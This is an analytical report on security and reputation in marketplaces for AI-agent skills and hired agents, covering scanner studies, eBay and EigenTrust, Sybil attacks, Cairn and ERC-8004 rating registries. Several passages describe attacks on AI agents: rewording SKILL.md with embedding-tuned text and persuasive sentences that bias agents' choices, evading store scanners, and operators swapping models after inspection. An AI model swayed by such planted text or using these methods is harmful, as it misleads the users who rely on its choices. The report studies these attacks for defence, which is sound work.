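Scanners also disagree when they examine the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the store skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those warnings came from one scanner alone, and all five agreed on only 33 skills. Rivera, Appel and Paz, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, also found little agreement among ClawHub's three scanners, which all flagged the same skill in 0.69% of cases. They present their data as a study of this disagreement and do not estimate how many skills are malicious.

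The three tools look for different things. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all the skills on ClawHub but only 7% of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious, so the skills it flagged were less likely than the others to get that verdict. Its warnings mostly concern how much damage a skill could do, and a useful skill with broad access could do a lot of damage. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206, but it agrees with ClawScan partly because ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before giving its verdict.

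### Looking at the project around a skill

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many warnings were false because scanners usually examine a skill by itself. For example, a skill that reads passwords can look alarming even if it belongs to a well-documented password manager. They took skills that both a Cisco scanner and a language model had flagged and compared each one with the GitHub project that contained it. Another language model judged whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked malicious. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

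The most reassuring result, 0.52%, describes a sample of flagged skills, so it doesn't measure the share of all skills that are dangerous. The sample also excluded ClawHub, the store that ClawHavoc attacked, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare. Two people inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign. This supports the general conclusion, but the sample is small. If 15% of the flagged projects had been malicious, a sample of 18 would still have contained none about one time in 20.

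An attacker who knew about the method could also build an innocent-looking project around a bad skill. The comparison is still a sensible second check after an alarm, and it costs about a cent per skill.

This evidence suggests that deliberately malicious skills usually made up well under 1% of a store in 2026, but that a single campaign could temporarily raise the share above 10%. A hiring agent that relied on the yearly average would have greatly underestimated the share of malicious skills on ClawHub at the end of January.

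### How well the scanners work

Yang and colleagues assembled 886 skills known to be malicious and 591 known to be benign, most of them written for research, and ran six scanners on them. ClawHub uses three of the six. The table gives each scanner's result with the language model that suited it best. Scanners marked "none" use only fixed rules.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
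|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (on ClawHub) | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (on ClawHub) | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | none | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rules | none | 7.4% | 0.0% |

ClawHub's rules never flagged a benign skill, but they missed more than 90% of malicious ones. They would be nearly useless alone, though they can safely block skills automatically when used alongside other checks.

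As with Agent Cards, even the best scanner, skill-vetter, would produce mostly false alarms in a real store. If 0.3% of ClawHub's 67,453 skills are malicious, it would catch about 192 of them and wrongly flag about 4,240 harmless ones, so only about one in 23 flagged skills would be malicious.

Yang and colleagues read the scanners' reports and found that 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key to the service that had issued it, which is how a customer normally logs in. Across three models, skill-vetter missed attacks in 177 cases, and in 151 of them its report mentioned the threat and then dismissed it. Clearer instructions can correct some of these errors, and a revised version of skill-vetter scored better in eight of nine test settings.

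### Winning by rewording a skill

Once a skill is in the store, its author can win users by editing the text in SKILL.md. Saha, Faghih and Feizi tested this in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (May 2026) with 100 skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories, including travel and tax. They changed only SKILL.md, not the skills' code.

Saha and colleagues first tested whether they could manipulate search rankings. Many registries convert a query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank skills by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The researchers added a short string of text to each skill, chosen to bring its embedding closer to that of a query such as "travel". Under one OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases.

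That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because each altered skill competed with only 20 others from its category, and a skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time. The top three is a better test. The altered skills reached it in 56% of cases, compared with about 15% by chance. The attack also depended on tuning the text to the right embedding model. Text tuned to other models reached the top ten in only 50% to 62% of cases.

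Counting downloads in the ranking gave some protection. Under a formula modelled on ClawHub's, altered skills with no downloads won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills at launch, but only 40% an hour later. Fake downloads would weaken that protection.

The second experiment is closer to hiring. Saha and colleagues gave an AI agent a task and two skills that did the same thing. One skill's description had an extra sentence that exaggerated its abilities, urged the agent to choose it, or described it as actively maintained or trustworthy. Across four models, with 2,000 trials each, the agents chose the skill with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time. An unbiased agent would have chosen it half the time.

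Real buyers rarely choose between identical products, so a competitor with a better price or record might overcome this advantage. But the result agrees with the earlier experiments on Agent Cards, where repeating a description was enough to win customers. All four models, including GPT-5, favoured the reworded skill, so the bias isn't limited to one developer's models.

Saha and colleagues also built a local imitation of ClawHub's checks and showed that malicious skills could evade it. Their results depend partly on the store's policy, because a skill that gets only a warning remains available to any agent that ignores warnings.

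### Why a remote agent is harder to vet

Suppose the visa firm publishes its checker as a skill on ClawHub. The store can read every file, compute a fingerprint of the files and rescan the skill whenever the firm submits a new version. The travel agent can use the fingerprint to confirm that it downloaded the same files the store inspected. If the skill proves harmful, investigators can work out what it did.

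Some stores already give up part of this control. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory keep links to skills on GitHub, and their installation tools download the files from there. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned projects. A stranger could have registered the old account names and put different files at the same addresses. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this and advised the stores to distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

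Even a skill hosted in the store can depend on content outside the store. One of the five skills Unit 42 found, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before it answered any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing that list. ClawHub's daily scans would have found the same skill files even if the advice had changed.

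The problem is greater with a hired agent, because all of its software runs on the operator's machines. A store could check the visa firm's identity, read its Agent Card and send it some sample applications, but it would have no program to inspect. The operator could switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the agent's instructions right after the test, without submitting a new version. The MCP Registry has the same problem with remote tools.

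Hiring a remote agent avoids one danger of downloading a skill. The malware in ClawHavoc could search the victim's whole computer, whereas a remote visa checker receives only what the travel agent sends. For a job that needs no private data, hiring may well be the safer choice. But a visa check needs the traveller's documents, and neither the travel agent nor the store can see what happens to them afterwards.

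A store could still vet remote agents by testing them repeatedly. It would have to send the tests from accounts that looked like ordinary customers, because an operator that recognised an inspector could use its best model only for the inspection. Showing that a provider has swapped its model is a separate technical problem.

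## eBay and file sharing: what reputation can do against false identities

A store that tests remote agents has to disguise its tests as ordinary jobs, but customers can judge a provider by the real jobs they give it. A reputation system collects these customers' opinions and shows them to future customers. Much of the theory comes from the auction site eBay and from the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, where strangers copied files from each other's computers with no company in charge.

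### One dealer under eight names

Buyers on eBay usually paid before the seller shipped the item. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. A user's score was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good score was worth to a seller. They worked with John Swanson, a postcard dealer whose account had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson opened seven new accounts with no ratings and prepared pairs of similar lots of old postcards. A random draw determined which lot in each pair he sold under his established account. He gave the same service under every account.

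Across 198 pairs, the old account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the old account 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%. Some of the premium may come from buyers who already knew Swanson. People who had left feedback for the old account made up 24% of the bidding on its lots and 11% of the bidding on the new accounts' lots.

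A premium of this size gives sellers a modest reason to stay honest. A seller who took $15 and shipped nothing would gain as much as the premium on about a dozen honest sales at that price. On a two-dollar visa check, the 8.1% premium is 16 cents, and a passport scan could be worth far more than that to a thief.

### Why bad ratings are rare

Sellers on eBay received a negative rating only 1% of the time. About half of buyers left feedback, though they gained nothing by it, and Resnick and colleagues compare a positive rating to saying thank you. Fear may also have kept some buyers from leaving negative ratings. Friedman and Resnick (2001) mention in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because users expected to receive one in return.

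When nearly everyone has a good score, the rare complaints are the most useful part of the record. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with no previous neutral or negative rating received one on 0.7% of sales, while those with exactly one received another on 2.5%.

Buyers seem to have missed this. In a second experiment, the researchers bought postcards from three of Swanson's new accounts and left one or two complaints on each. These accounts then sold 14 of 35 lots, against 16 of 35 for similar accounts with no complaints, and buyers did not offer measurably lower prices. The sample was small, but the result is plausible because eBay showed only the total score beside each item, and most buyers probably did not click through to the complaints. An AI agent could easily read all of them.

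Ratings work better for postcards than for visa checks, because a buyer can see the postcard that arrived, while a traveller may rate a visa checker weeks before she can tell whether its answer was right.

### The price of a fresh start

Swanson's new accounts earned less than the old one, even though the same honest dealer ran them all. Friedman and Resnick showed why a market may need to treat newcomers this way when anyone can get a new name for free.

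In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. After every round, a share *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the moves made under a name in earlier rounds, and the record is always accurate.

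If players can't change names, honesty is easy to sustain because everyone refuses to cooperate with a player who broke the rules in the last round, which makes cheating not worthwhile. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point and come back as a newcomer. To prevent this, anyone starting under a new name has to lose at least a point. That includes real newcomers, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Established players sometimes take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own.

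The market could instead trust newcomers and punish everybody whenever anyone cheated. This would deter cheating, but a single mistyped key would set off the punishment. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the market is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than paying dues. The average payoff per round is then about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the market loses about 5% of its value.

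The dues can be an entry fee, but the right fee is hard to set. An amount that deters a rich cheat may keep out honest newcomers with little money. In the visa market, a discount would be the wrong kind of dues because it would not protect the passport. A hiring agent could instead give an unknown checker only jobs without private documents until it had a record. Friedman and Resnick consider such slow starts less efficient than a direct transfer to established players, since they limit useful trade, but their model does not include the risk of exposing private documents.

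They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market. They explain the cryptography by analogy with a paper envelope. A user seals a new pseudonym in the envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym, so she can trade under a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

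### EigenTrust: whose opinion counts

Friedman and Resnick assumed an accurate record, but fake reviews make the record inaccurate. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina tried to limit the damage by giving more weight to opinions from participants who are themselves well rated. They designed their algorithm, EigenTrust, for file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake or damaged files. Each computer in such a network is called a peer.

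Peer *i* first subtracts its bad downloads from peer *j* from its good ones, which gives *s*ᵢⱼ. It treats negative totals as zero and divides each total by the sum of them all:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

Every peer therefore has exactly one unit of trust to hand out, and a cheat gains nothing by awarding a friend a million points. The algorithm then updates each peer's overall score, *t*ᵢ, again and again until the scores settle:

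new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *a p*ᵢ.

The bracket sums every peer's opinion of peer *i*, weighted by the current score of the peer giving it. The last term gives a fixed share *a* of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. For all other peers, *p*ᵢ is zero.

In an invented network of four peers, *a* = 0.2. Peer A is pre-trusted and has received good files only from B. B has received nine good files from A and one from X. The same cheat runs X and Y, which vouch only for each other.

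| Peer | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pre-trusted) | 100% | 20% | 77.6% | 47.2% |
| B (honest) | 0% | 80% | 16% | 37.7% |
| X (cheat) | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Y (cheat) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The cheat ends up with 15% of the trust. Without the pre-trusted share, the cheat would end up with all of it, because B would pass a tenth of its trust to X in every round and none would come back. If the cheat added a hundred fake peers that vouched only for each other and for X and Y, the group's total would still be 15%.

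But one fake friend does help X. If X worked alone and vouched for nobody, EigenTrust would send X's trust back to A, and X's score would be 3.4%. Y's praise raises it to 8.4%.

### What still got through

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks of about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varied the number of cheats. When 40% of peers were cheats that praised each other and sent only bad files, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% were bad with it. Honest peers' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%.

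Cheats did better when they behaved well some of the time. In a network where about a quarter of the peers were cheats, they did the most harm by sending good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They needed fewer good uploads when some of them sent only good files, earned trust and passed it to partners that sent only bad ones. To spread 5,000 bad files, they needed about 400 good uploads this way, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer mixed good files with bad.

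Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests and good files otherwise. This gap was tolerable for a network that mostly traded music. But a visa checker that gave good advice to everyone and sold one passport scan in a hundred would do serious harm while keeping a very good score.

Newcomers are another weak point. A peer with a score of zero would otherwise never get a chance to prove itself, so the simulated system sent 10% of download requests to such peers. An attacker with thousands of new identities could receive most of those requests, using each identity to send one bad file and then discarding that identity. Honest newcomers would then hardly ever get a request.

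The method also depends on who chooses the pre-trusted peers, because the protection fails if one of them belongs to the cheat. In a market for AI agents, a registry's operator might choose them, and other operators would have reason to lobby for a place on the list.

### Why nobody can count strangers

Many defences rely on asking several independent parties. The travel agent could send the same papers to three visa checkers and accept the majority's answer, but this is useless if one operator runs all three. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined whether a participant could detect this without help from an authority.

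Douceur assumed that participants know each other only through messages. The only direct way to prove that two names belong to two parties is then to have them do something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Four results follow, each with a short proof.

The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with *ρ* times that participant's computing power can solve *ρ* puzzles in the same time and pass as *ρ* participants. If a network admits phones, somebody with the computing power of 10,000 phones can have 10,000 identities. Everyone also has to solve the puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve one after another and collect identities without limit.

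Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If the network accepts anyone who has *q* vouchers, attackers who control *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even a weak attacker can gain many identities if the honest members don't coordinate their tests of newcomers. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can use the same computer to pass the tests of a different group of ten each time, and end up with 100 identities.

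Douceur concluded that a large network can't prevent Sybil attacks without an authority, because its members will never have nearly equal resources or test everyone at once. The authority can be implicit, such as the bodies that allocate internet addresses. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must ensure that each party gets only one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to do this. ANS has an authority, but the owner of a single domain can register any number of agents under it.

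Kamvar and colleagues proposed making newcomers solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. This test would poorly suit a market where the honest participants are also programs.

### When everyone sees the same score

A reputation system might still be able to let false identities in but make them worthless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of scores, which they called symmetric, can't achieve this. As Traupman explains the term, a score is symmetric if relabelling the participants changes nothing, so it depends only on the pattern of ratings. eBay's score is symmetric, because a positive rating adds one point whoever leaves it. EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers is not, because its formula treats those peers differently from everyone else.

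An attacker can exploit a symmetric score by copying the pattern of ratings. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents and the best-rated one is an honest visa checker. The attacker creates 1,000 fake agents and has them rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The two halves of the market now have identical ratings, so the fake copy of the best checker must get the same score as the original, and the attacker owns one of the two top-rated agents.

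This argument assumes that identities are free and that fake members can post any ratings they like about each other. Its standard is also strict, because a score fails if fake identities ever bring any advantage. If every rating cost a dollar, copying a large market would be expensive, though still possible. Some public scores may therefore still be useful, but a better formula for averaging ratings can't replace a cost or a limit on identities.

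Asymmetric scores can meet the strict standard because they start from a particular observer or from chosen participants whom the attacker can't copy. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions that make a score Sybil-proof when it follows paths of trust outward from an observer. Maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes, is one such score.

### Two pipes of ten units

Suppose the travel agent has done business with two honest firms, A and B. Each link between parties has a capacity in dollars, which limits how much trust can pass through it. A has a $10 link to one of a cheat's accounts, and B has a $10 link to another. No other honest party has dealt with the cheat.

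The cheat now creates 500 more accounts and records deals of a million dollars between them. However large those internal links are, all trust from the travel agent has to pass through one of the two $10 links before it reaches the group. The most that can get through is

10 + 10 = 20.

A longer chain of fake accounts can't carry more than its narrowest link, and splitting one account into several doesn't widen the links from A and B. The cheat can increase its share only by gaining more trust from honest parties.

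To keep the total loss at $20, the method also needs every deal to use up capacity until the buyer reports that it went well. If the travel agent instead calculated the flow separately for each purchase, each of the 500 accounts might appear safe to trust with $20, and the losses could add up to $10,000.

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies this method to online marketplaces. A successful sale creates a link between buyer and seller with a capacity equal to the price, and further sales between them increase that capacity. Before a new purchase, Bazaar calculates the maximum flow between the two parties and flags the purchase if the flow is less than the price. Otherwise, it reserves capacity equal to the price along the paths between them. Positive feedback releases the reserved capacity and creates or enlarges their direct link, whereas a complaint permanently removes the reserved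 capacity.

If the travel agent paid one of the cheat's accounts $15 and got nothing, it would complain, leaving only $5 of capacity. The next $15 purchase from any of the cheat's accounts would then fail the check. The cheat could build up more capacity through honest sales, but could then steal only about as much as it had honestly sold.

This is a much stronger guarantee than an average rating, but it covers only losses that buyers notice and that prices reflect. A visa checker with 100 satisfied customers at two dollars each has $200 of capacity, but 100 stolen passport scans could cost the passports' owners far more. To protect the traveller, the travel agent would have to base the size of the deal on the harm a leaked passport could do. Few new checkers would then have enough capacity to get the job.

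Honest newcomers have no links, so they need someone to vouch for them or a safer form of payment, such as escrow. Maximum flow also doesn't protect a seller's rank, because a cheat that can't raise its own flow with fake accounts may still be able to lower a rival's by cutting a link the rival depended on.

Some later designs accept a limited amount of cheating. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) studies the trade-off among resisting Sybils, working without a trusted party and suiting many kinds of market.

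### When the seller is a program

All of these systems treat past behavior under a name as evidence of future behavior under that name. This was reasonable on eBay, because the same person would probably still be packing the postcards next month. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with an agent whose code changes.

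An update can make the old record misleading. Suppose a visa checker has done 1,000 jobs, 990 of them well, and its operator then switches to a cheap model that gets only 70% right. After another 100 jobs, its overall success rate is still 96.4%, though 30 of the last 100 travellers got bad advice. If the record restarted with each version, customers would notice the drop sooner, but an honest firm would lose its history whenever it fixed a bug.

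A better approach is to record the software's performance separately from the operator's conduct. How accurately the checker reads bank statements depends mainly on the software, so that record should belong to the version. Whether anyone sells the passport scans depends on the operator, so that record should survive an update. If the business is sold, the accuracy record should carry over if the software is unchanged, but the conduct record should not, because different people now have access to the scans.

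Selling names can sometimes encourage honesty. An operator who is about to close has no future customers to lose and might cheat the last ones. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which owners stay honest until they leave because a good name sells for a higher price. The benefit comes from sales that customers can't see. A public record of the sale would warn the travel agent, but it would also reduce the price of the name and the seller's reason to behave well.

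Copies of an agent create a different problem. A postcard dealer can pack only so many parcels a week, but an operator can run 10,000 copies of a visa checker at once. If the copies share one record, a customer's rating of any copy is useful to the others' customers. But the copies also share faults, so an update that misreads expiry dates could affect thousands of travellers before any of them reached a consulate. If the operator sells the same program under three names, a travel agent that consults all three to check an answer will get the same mistake from each.

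An agent's record in one kind of work may be a poor guide to how well it does another. An agent could earn excellent ratings for flight bookings and use them to win visa work. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a separate score for each topic, but so far they have tested this only in simulations.

### Cairn: agents that rate what they use

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that adapts these ideas to AI agents. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and posts a rating afterwards. For the coding agent Claude Code, a small language model can write the ratings automatically. The model gives the lowest score to anything that attempts a prompt injection.

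A rating consists of a score *s* from 0 to 1 and a weight *w* for the strength of the evidence. Direct use gets a weight of 1, and inspection without use gets 0.5. Cairn keeps two running totals for each provider, *α* for good experience and *β* for bad, which define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Both start at 1. Each rating adds *ws* to *α* and *w*(1 − *s*) to *β*. Let *n* be the total weight of evidence, *α* + *β* − 2. The published score is

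*c* × *α*/(*α* + *β*) + (1 − *c*) × ½, where *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3).

The confidence *c* pulls the score towards one half when there is little evidence. An unrated provider has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. One rating of the lowest possible value reduces the score only to 0.458, so a single liar can't ruin a newcomer's reputation.

Cairn also halves the weight of old evidence every three days. A visa checker with 20 recent perfect ratings has a score of 0.90. If nobody rates it again, the score falls to 0.82 after three days and 0.63 after nine. After twelve days its confidence is below 0.3, the default minimum for a recommendation. This limits how long an agent can benefit from its old record after a bad update. It also helps cheats, because 20 recent ratings of zero give a score of 0.10, which rises to 0.37 after nine days without new ratings. An operator with a terrible record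 could wait for it to fade instead of taking a new name.

Chard and colleagues simulated several kinds of dishonest agent, averaging 100 runs for each setting:

- Agents that gave wrong answers were easy to identify if customers kept using them. The F1 score, which combines how many liars the system caught with how many of its accusations were right, was 1.00 when customers chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher-rated agents. It fell to 0.07 when customers refused to use anyone below a cut-off.
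- Slanderers gave every other agent a zero. They did little damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the system wrongly condemned nearly all honest agents.
- Colluders praised their own group and slandered everyone else. With random choice of partners, the system detected them only while most raters were honest.
- Camouflaged agents behaved well at first and then gave only wrong answers. The system detected 95% of them before the simulation ended.

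The 0.07 means that ratings stopped arriving, so the system could no longer tell who was lying. It does not mean that customers with a cut-off suffered most, since the cut-off also kept work away from the liars. To keep ratings arriving, some customers have to keep trying doubtful providers, preferably on jobs that put no private information at risk. The camouflage result is encouraging for sudden and complete changes in behaviour, but these agents were wrong every time after they switched. A checker that cheated one customer in a hundred would be much harder to find.

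A related weakness is that Cairn's search tool often misses badly rated entries. In a test on 218 real tools and data sources, it placed the right one in its top five only 34% of the time when most of its ratings were bad, compared with 72% for the others. A travel agent searching for visa checkers may therefore never see the warnings about the worst ones.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes. A second model largely agreed with the first, which suggests the ratings are consistent, but nobody checked them against the agents' conduct in paid work. The study is therefore better evidence that popularity differs from quality than that Cairn can recognise an honest seller.

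The simulations of slander and collusion depend on an honest majority, but in a Sybil attack one operator can create enough fake identities to outnumber the honest raters. With the published formula, 500 fake perfect ratings would give a bad visa checker a score above 0.99, ahead of an honest rival with 20 real ones. The formula has no term for the rater's reputation. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. Posting a rating requires an access key, so Cairn's resistance to Sybil attacks depends largely on how many keys one operator can get.

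## ERC-8004: agent ratings on public blockchains

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. Unlike Cairn, which controls who gets an access key, it lets anyone with a blockchain wallet list or rate an agent, and no company can delete these entries. The registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and about four days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

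### Three registries

Suppose the visa firm registers its checker. The Identity Registry gives the checker a number and a token of the same type as a digital collectible. Whoever holds the token owns the listing. The token links to a registration file, where the firm gives the checker's name, description and service addresses, which can include the address of an A2A Agent Card. The firm can also name a payment wallet after proving with a signature that it controls the wallet. If the firm sells the token, the registry removes the wallet's address from the listing, but the ratings remain.

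After a job, the travel agent can rate the checker in the Reputation Registry. A rating is a number with up to two free-text tags that describe what it measures, such as "uptime". The travel agent can add a link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment, but the registry doesn't require or check this file. According to QuickNode (2026), a company that provides access to blockchains, anyone may rate an agent except its owner and the addresses the owner has authorised to manage it. Only the wallet that posted a rating can withdraw it, and a withdrawn rating stays visible. Anyone can reply to a rating, for example to show that the customer got a refund.

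The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies the inputs and outputs of a job, and the validator posts a result. The validator might rerun the job, or rely on secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. Each validation service sets its own methods and its own penalties for false results.

| Registry | Stored in the registry | Usually stored elsewhere | Who can write to it |
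|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | the agent's number, owner, payment wallet and link to its file | the registration file | anyone can register an agent; its owner can update it |
| Reputation | the rating, its tags and whether the reviewer withdrew it | details of the job and any proof of payment | anyone except the agent's owner and managers |
| Validation | the validator, the agent and the result | the work and the evidence | the owner asks for a check; the named validator answers |

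Nobody checks the name in a registration file, so a thief can register an agent called "Visa Firm" for the price of a transaction. The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), gave each agent a web domain but left customers to confirm that the agent and domain belonged together. A program on a blockchain can't read a website, so an automatic check would have needed an outside service to report what the site contained.

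### Why the standard leaves so much out

The registries collect ratings but don't recommend agents. De Rossi and colleagues wanted separate services to score, audit and insure agents, using methods too complex to run on a blockchain. They also wanted one format for jobs with very different risks, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing a disease. Customer ratings might be enough for someone buying a pizza, but a hospital could require a validator to check every answer.

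Providers don't have to pay a deposit either. A post in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* argues that a deposit gives most applications too little security unless somebody can verify the work and settle disputes, and that one fixed scheme would suit only some kinds of agent. This is a fair point, since a visa checker's deposit would help the traveller only if someone could decide whether the advice was wrong.

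The rules for ratings loosened as the standard developed. In the first draft, the ledger recorded only that a provider had allowed a customer to give feedback, and the customer published the rating in a separate file. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site put a score from 0 to 100 on the ledger but still required the provider's signed permission. The registries now in use accept almost any number as a score and don't require the provider's permission.

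The permission rule had done little to stop fake praise, because a dishonest operator could sign permissions for 500 fake customers. It had made slander harder, since a rival needed the victim's signature, but it also let a bad provider withhold permission from customers who might complain. Dropping the rule made honest complaints and slander equally easy to post.

The designers never presented the raw average as trustworthy. In the later draft on Ethereum's site, they warned that fake identities could inflate an agent's reputation, and that the standard could not guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities worked. They expected other services to rate the reviewers. Under the current rules, a program that requests an average must list the reviewers to include. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, repeats this requirement and describes it as protection against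 Sybil attacks, which use fake identities. But a careless developer can still get the unfiltered average by fetching the list of everyone who has rated the agent and submitting all of it.

### Many registrations, few working agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a June 2026 study by Xiong, Li and colleagues, examined how people use the registries. It covers 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BSC and Base from launch to 13 May 2026.

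| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file with at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row comes to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of all registrations, so a hiring agent that picked a registration at random would usually find nothing to hire. The count may leave out some working agents, because Xiong and colleagues rejected any file without the standard's exact identifier. It may also include agents whose declared services don't work.

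Mass registration explains much of this. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all the agents, and the largest created 182. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents there. Across the three blockchains, 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC, had essentially the same one-line description of a trading agent. Some of the concentration is harmless. For example, the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

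Of the 28,592 agents on Base with at least one rating, 11,800 had no link to a registration file, so a customer who looked them up in the registry would have found no way to contact them.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a hiring agent can rely on it:

- All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
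- A few dishonest ratings can't move the average as far as their author likes.
- Each rating reflects a real job that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the Reputation Registry meets none of them.

The first condition fails because reviewers use the number to record different things, including stars, percentages, response times, and an agent's revenue in dollars. If one customer gives the visa checker 90 out of 100 and another records a response time of 900 milliseconds, the average is a meaningless 495. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Selecting ratings by tag helps only partly. Ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

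To test the second condition, suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its operator wants to raise the average to *τ* by adding *k* ratings at the maximum value, *v*ₘₐₓ. The new average is

(*nm* + *k v*ₘₐₓ)/(*n* + *k*).

Setting this equal to *τ* and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*v*ₘₐₓ − *τ*).

If the visa checker has ten ratings averaging 80, its operator needs 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10 more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median rating on Base cost $0.0027 in transaction fees, so ten would cost about 3 cents there, compared with about 4 cents on BSC and 55 cents on Ethereum. Reaching an average of 99 instead would take 190 ratings of 100, which would still cost only about 51 cents on Base.

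This calculation assumes a maximum rating of 100, which the registry doesn't enforce. A single rating of 190 would also raise the checker's average to 90, because (800 + 190)/11 = 90. A rival could lower an agent's average with a large negative rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. A hiring agent can ignore impossible values, but that wouldn't remove the ten ratings of 100, which look ordinary.

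The third condition fails because hardly any reviewers supply evidence. On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task, compared with 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. Some of these reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others could have used a free service or paid by another method, so their ratings aren't necessarily fake, but a hiring agent has no way to confirm most of them.

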